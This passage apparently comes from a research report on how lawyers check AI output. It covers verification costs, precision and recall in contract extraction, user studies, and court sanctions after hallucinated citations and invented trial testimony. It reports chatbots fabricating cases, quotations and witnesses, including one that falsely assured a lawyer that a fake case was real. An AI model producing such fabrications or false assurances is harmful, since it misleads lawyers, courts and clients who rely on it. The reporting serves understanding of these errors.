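The students were new to this work, had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case as court staff, and used the tool for only one session. Worledge and colleagues, who are planning a year-long study at the court, warn that reviewers could come to trust the tool too much or too little over weeks and months. A clerk who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully than a student who has just learned that the tool makes mistakes.

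### How quotations lower the cost of checking

The tool in the trial first searched a file of about 55 pages for the four or ten most relevant ones. A language model, GPT-4.1, then copied out the quotations and tables it needed to assess the requirement. Ordinary software looked for each of these in the original documents and discarded any it could not find. The model then wrote its recommendation using the evidence that remained. This check would normally stop an invented quotation from reaching the reviewer, but the model could still misread a genuine one.

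In the cost model, a quotation reduces the time needed to check an item. It can also help reviewers catch a larger share of false items, because they can compare the answer with the source instead of judging whether it sounds plausible. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice. But explanations that pointed to evidence users could check reduced this over-reliance.

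The time savings fit this account. Students saved at least 30% of their time on the four requirements that involved looking through several pages for particular facts. They saved only 7% on agreement to the debt, where the evidence was in one place, and 18% on the chain of ownership, which took more reasoning. A quotation shortens the search for a fact, but the reviewer still has to decide what the quoted passage means.

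Highlighting can help readers even without a written answer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested AI highlighting and AI summaries with 206 law students reading legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One plausible explanation is that students who want to check a summary have to go back to the complaint, while highlights are already in it.

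Quotations are much less helpful when the tool reports that something is missing. The default-judgment tool could show a student the sentence that gave the date of the last payment, but it had no sentence to show if the date was absent. The student then had to search the file or trust a tool that had processed no more than ten pages of it. The same problem arises when a tool reports "no related clause". Quotations therefore make false items easier to reject but do little to reveal missed ones.

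Highlights may even make reviewers more likely to overlook what the tool missed. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Participants missed far fewer cancers inside the marked areas, but they relied too heavily on the marks. If the same happens with contracts, a lawyer who reads only around the highlighted clauses could miss an exception 40 pages later. Faster checking is therefore safest when the tool's recall is already high.

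### A retrieval tool against a reasoning model

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) measured the errors left in finished work. According to LLRX, they gave legal tasks to 127 law students. Some used Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources. Others used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, and some worked without AI. Both products greatly increased productivity.

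Work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI. Students who used o1-preview produced better legal analysis but introduced hallucinations. They were free to edit the model's output but evidently did not remove all the unsupported material.

Retrieval may explain the difference, since it gives students sources to check, but the two products also used different models and interfaces, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. Both products are now old, as the researchers tested them in late 2024. The finding that people's own work contains hallucinations is more likely to last, and it is a reason to compare a legal tool with ordinary practice instead of perfection.

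None of these experiments measured lawyers' or law students' time and trust when using versions of the same tool that differed only in precision or recall. Neither did the earlier studies of legal tasks that Worledge and colleagues review, which include one where 59 law students drafted documents with GPT-4 and another where four lawyers tested a model for checking compliance with dataset licences. The scheduling experiment comes closest, and its users preferred high recall. The claim that false items reduce lawyers' trust more than misses do is therefore inferred from experiments with gauges, sonar images and baggage scans.

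### What people say about checking

Surveys can show what users have encountered and how they say they respond, though they cannot fill that gap. Stated trust seems to be related to behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI advice, people who reported more trust were much more likely to accept the AI's help. Participants accepted wrong advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and rejected good advice most often when they rated it below 5.

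*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. Of these, 42.1% said they had come across fabricated case citations several times, 36.8% occasionally and 21.1% never. More than half (52.6%) said they only sometimes checked AI output against another source. Most (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

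Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after they have been caught out, though they note that a survey taken at one time cannot establish this. Causation could equally run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones, and some who reported none may never have checked.

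If bad experiences do lead to more checking, some loss of trust is useful. It becomes harmful when students check more than the risk justifies or give up on a tool that would have helped them. The survey can't show how much loss of trust is too much, because it did not compare the students' answers with their work. It also used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students generally.

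Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States, all but one of them current or former public defenders. Nine called current AI output unhelpful or unreliable for their work, and all 17 stressed that people must verify it. One defender described research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases don't support.

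Despite their doubts, 16 of the 17 were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence, such as hours of police body-camera footage that they often have no time to watch. One said a program had saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward. Some still planned to watch the recordings themselves as a case progressed, partly to catch anything the AI had missed. For them, as for the buyer's lawyers who reread every contract, doubts about recall limit the time a tool can save.

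Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, cite these interviews as showing that 85% of the defenders doubted AI could reliably verify research output. Since 85% of 17 people is about 14.5, not a whole number, the figure may come from an earlier stage of the study with fewer interviews. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for public defenders, let alone for lawyers in general.

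Stammbach and colleagues also report that experienced defenders at one New Jersey office put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that writes answers based on documents the user supplies. The defenders found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations, missed legal nuances and irrelevant material. The researchers and the office then built a search tool that returns passages from the office's own past briefs, with short AI summaries to help defenders decide which ones to open.

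The defenders graded the passages that the search tool returned and marked about a third as irrelevant. But those passages came from real briefs that colleagues had written, and a defender who finds one irrelevant can move on to the next.

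## Court cases and professional duties

If reviewers overlook a false item in an internal memo, nobody may notice it, but the opposing party and the judge both have reasons to look up what a court filing cites. Court records therefore show in unusual detail what can happen after unsupported output passes review.

### From invented cases to invented quotations

The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers cited half a dozen cases that did not exist. One of the lawyers had done the research with ChatGPT, which invented the cases. According to Above the Law (2023), he told the court that he had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and it had replied that it was. He had not checked the case anywhere else. In June 2023, the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. A specialist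 in court technology told Fortune (2023) that this was the first documented instance of potential professional misconduct by a lawyer using generative AI.

In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer used a tool made for lawyers to draft a brief, and every authority the brief cited existed. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case and was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for having led others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, then filed it.

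The Sixth Circuit's opinion on Howe's conduct, *United States v. Farris* (2026), identifies three quotations in Howe's briefs that do not appear in the sources cited. The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority. The briefs also misstated two of the court's own decisions. They said the court had reversed a sentence increase in one case, but the court had upheld the increase. In the other, the court had ruled for the defendant on a narrow counting question unrelated to Farris's appeal.

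Checking only that each authority existed would not have revealed any of these errors. Howe should have caught them by comparing the quotations with their sources, and he admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. The judges found the errors themselves. Their first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", and their opinion mentions no warning from the prosecution.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. Casetext, which then sold CoCounsel, advertised in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts", according to LLRX. The product has since changed, but the Sixth Circuit warned lawyers to learn a tool's weaknesses even if it comes from a trusted legal provider.

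### Invented trial testimony

*State v. Sandoval*, a New Mexico murder appeal, is closer to document extraction because the model had the source material. Stephen Aarons represented Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence. Aarons told the state's supreme court that he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

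A brief prepared with ChatGPT included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the brief also attributed false testimony about threats and the shooter's appearance to three real people, and misrepresented two earlier decisions.

The invented witnesses are fabricated extractions, and searching the transcript for their names should have exposed them. The false testimony attributed to real people is harder to detect because their names do appear in the transcript, so someone has to read what they said. Aarons did neither, telling the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*).

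NetForLawyers credits the supreme court with discovering the false testimony. In September 2026, the justices held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000, referred him for discipline and barred him from appearing before them until the disciplinary process ends. They also struck all the briefs, so Sandoval's appeal had to start again with a public defender. Aarons had not told his client about the errors or the contempt proceedings.

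ChatGPT added or changed something in all of the reported errors. Any helpful testimony that it left out would not have appeared in the brief.

### Firms with policies

Large firms have more people who could catch an error, but those people have to know there is something to check. In *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case from May 2026, a judge questioned a citation submitted by a junior associate at Pinsent Masons. The associate replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. Goodman reports in the Law Society Gazette that the lawyers responsible for the case did not know the associate had used AI. The judge could read the associate's chat with the tool, which contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. He admonished the firm, which apologised and referred itself to its regulator.

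*From Process to Evidence* describes a similar failure in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case decided in June 2026. The firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them filed hallucinated material. The court ordered that lawyer to take training courses on AI tools.

### Who checks when the filer does not

Liu and colleagues point out in their work on citation checkers that when a filer doesn't check citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. They cite several cases in which lawyers said they hadn't checked because they lacked time.

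A single fictitious citation can make a reader doubt the whole document. In Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026), the opponent pointed out one fictitious case and several irrelevant ones in a brief. The court then examined the brief more closely and found errors in at least 13 of its 31 citations.

A lawyer who files false citations sometimes has to pay for the work of finding them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, opposing lawyers discovered the false citations. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer who filed them obscured and repeated the errors instead of correcting them, and the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge, apparently in the same case, later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the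 lawyers who had found the false citations.

Lawyers on the same side can also have too little time to check a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief in which the court found false authorities. The judge ruled that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute.

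Opposing lawyers are a less reliable safeguard against AI errors if they also use AI carelessly. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case for careless AI use.

These cases give some idea of the harm a false item can do. In the earlier example, a false quotation in a filed brief took the litigator 100 hours to deal with. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found a median payment of $3,000 among 158 US cases in which a court ordered lawyers to pay a penalty or fees. That equals ten hours at $300 an hour. Using ten hours instead of 100 lowers the litigator's threshold for returning a passage from 94% to about 61%. But the payments don't include the filer's own time or the client's delay. The $39,000 award equals 130 hours at the same rate, so 100 hours is plausible for a bad case.

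Sanction amounts also depend on how lawyers behave after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Sanctions are therefore an imprecise measure of the harm an error caused.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a case when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, although he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He has a commercial interest in the problem because he also offers a citation checker with paid plans (*Database of AI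 hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The database has grown quickly.

| Date | Cases | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | 1,598 | 5.2 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.8 |

*From Process to Evidence* gives the latest count, more than 2,293 cases. The number of cases Charlotin added roughly doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, then levelled off. These additions are dated by when he recorded the cases, which can be some time after the errors occurred.

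Of the 1,492 US cases that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases had a record of a professional sanction. The AI tool was recorded in only 117 of the 587 lawyers' cases. About half of the recorded tools were versions of ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 cases involved a product sold to lawyers. Because the tool was not recorded in most cases, these numbers are not enough to determine which tool is safest.

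eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) considers whether people are simply getting better at spotting these errors. It doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak. A case enters the database only if a court discusses the error, and courts have little reason to recheck filings in cases that have ended.

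More people are also using AI, so the number of cases could have risen even if users had become more careful. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share containing text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

### What court records leave out

The database's figure of 2,293 cannot be used to calculate the chance that an AI-assisted brief contains a false citation, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many were free of errors, or how many contained errors that everyone overlooked. The controlled tests described earlier are better evidence of how often models fabricate citations.

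The records also capture false items much better than missed ones. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common error and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. A reader can detect all of these by comparing the filing with a source, but to notice that a brief leaves out an important case, the reader has to know that the case exists.

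Suppose 50 of 1,000 briefs cite an invented case and another 50 omit an important real one. If courts notice 25 of the invented cases and one of the omissions, the public record will contain 25 invented cases for every omission, even though the two errors are equally common. Anyone who used that record to balance precision against recall would give far too much weight to precision.

Misses may do less harm in litigation than in other legal work. If a lawyer overlooks a case that helps the opponent, the opponent has a strong reason to cite it, and the judge can then consider it without sanctioning anyone. But the opponent has little reason to cite a case that would help the lawyer's client.

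Contract review has no such opponent checking the output. The errors in Farris, Sandoval and *Cork v Smith* all came to light in court, and none involved a loss in a transaction. Contract disputes are the most common category among the US lawyers' cases in Vaquill's count, with 135. These cases are not evidence of mistakes in contract review, because the category describes the subject of the lawsuit and the hallucinated material was in the court proceedings.

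Goodman quotes David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka, who calls court hallucinations the most obvious kind of AI error because a cited rule either exists or does not. He says a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal is much harder to spot. Alex Smith of iManage adds that a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Both work for companies that sell software to lawyers, but their explanation is sound.

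For example, a buyer who loses a customer because of a missed change-of-control clause could absorb the loss or settle privately with the seller or the lawyers. Even if the dispute reached court, the judgment might not mention an extraction tool. The database could therefore contain few such cases even if these losses were common.

### The duty to verify

In the United States, the main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. It advises lawyers to understand an AI tool's capabilities and limitations and to check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. *From Process to Evidence* explains that lawyers may check less if earlier testing has given them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

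The ABA therefore does not require lawyers to check every item in every case, contrary to the first premise of the argument for precision. A firm that has tested a tool on similar contracts could reasonably check only some of its output. In Farris, however, the Sixth Circuit instructed lawyers to examine every citation they present in court filings.

New rules also mainly address false items. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing a document to ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. Lawyers' general duty of competence also covers important omissions, but *From Process to Evidence* points out that lawyers cannot meet this duty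 just by reviewing the output.

The paper's main argument is that lawyers lack the evidence they need to use the ABA's allowance. To decide how much to check, they need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies mostly measure failure rates, for a few tools at one point in time. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, yet its ethics guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy.

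A firm can also draw the wrong conclusions from its own experience. A lawyer might test a tool on summaries of short documents and then use it to draft arguments from long ones, where it may fail more often. The developer can change the model without changing its name, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

This argument is stronger for drafting than for extraction. The paper accepts that good evidence supports technology-assisted review, because lawyers can measure its errors on labelled samples. They can measure extraction errors the same way, on labelled contracts. The published contract tests use public agreements and mostly older models, so they cannot replace a firm's own test, but they show how to run one.

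As in document review, measuring precision takes much less work than measuring recall. Suppose the buyer's lawyers want to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the clauses a tool returns are wrong. Finding no errors in a random sample of 59 returned clauses would be enough, and checking them would take about two hours at two minutes each.

To be equally confident that the tool finds at least 90% of change-of-control clauses, the lawyers would need to test it on 29 of them with no misses. This clause appeared in 26 of the 102 CUAD test contracts, and at that rate the lawyers would have to read about 114 contracts to find 29. At 90 minutes per contract, that would take 171 hours, compared with 450 hours to read all 300, though they could read faster if they looked only for this clause. Even a tool that finds 95% of the clauses would have only about a 23% chance of finding all 29.

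A firm can therefore check fairly cheaply whether what a tool returns is reliable, but finding what the tool misses may cost more than a single deal can justify. *From Process to Evidence* proposes shared benchmarks and software that lets firms run standard tests on their own documents. Shared tests would spread the cost of measuring recall across many firms, but each firm would still need to check that its contracts resemble those in the test.
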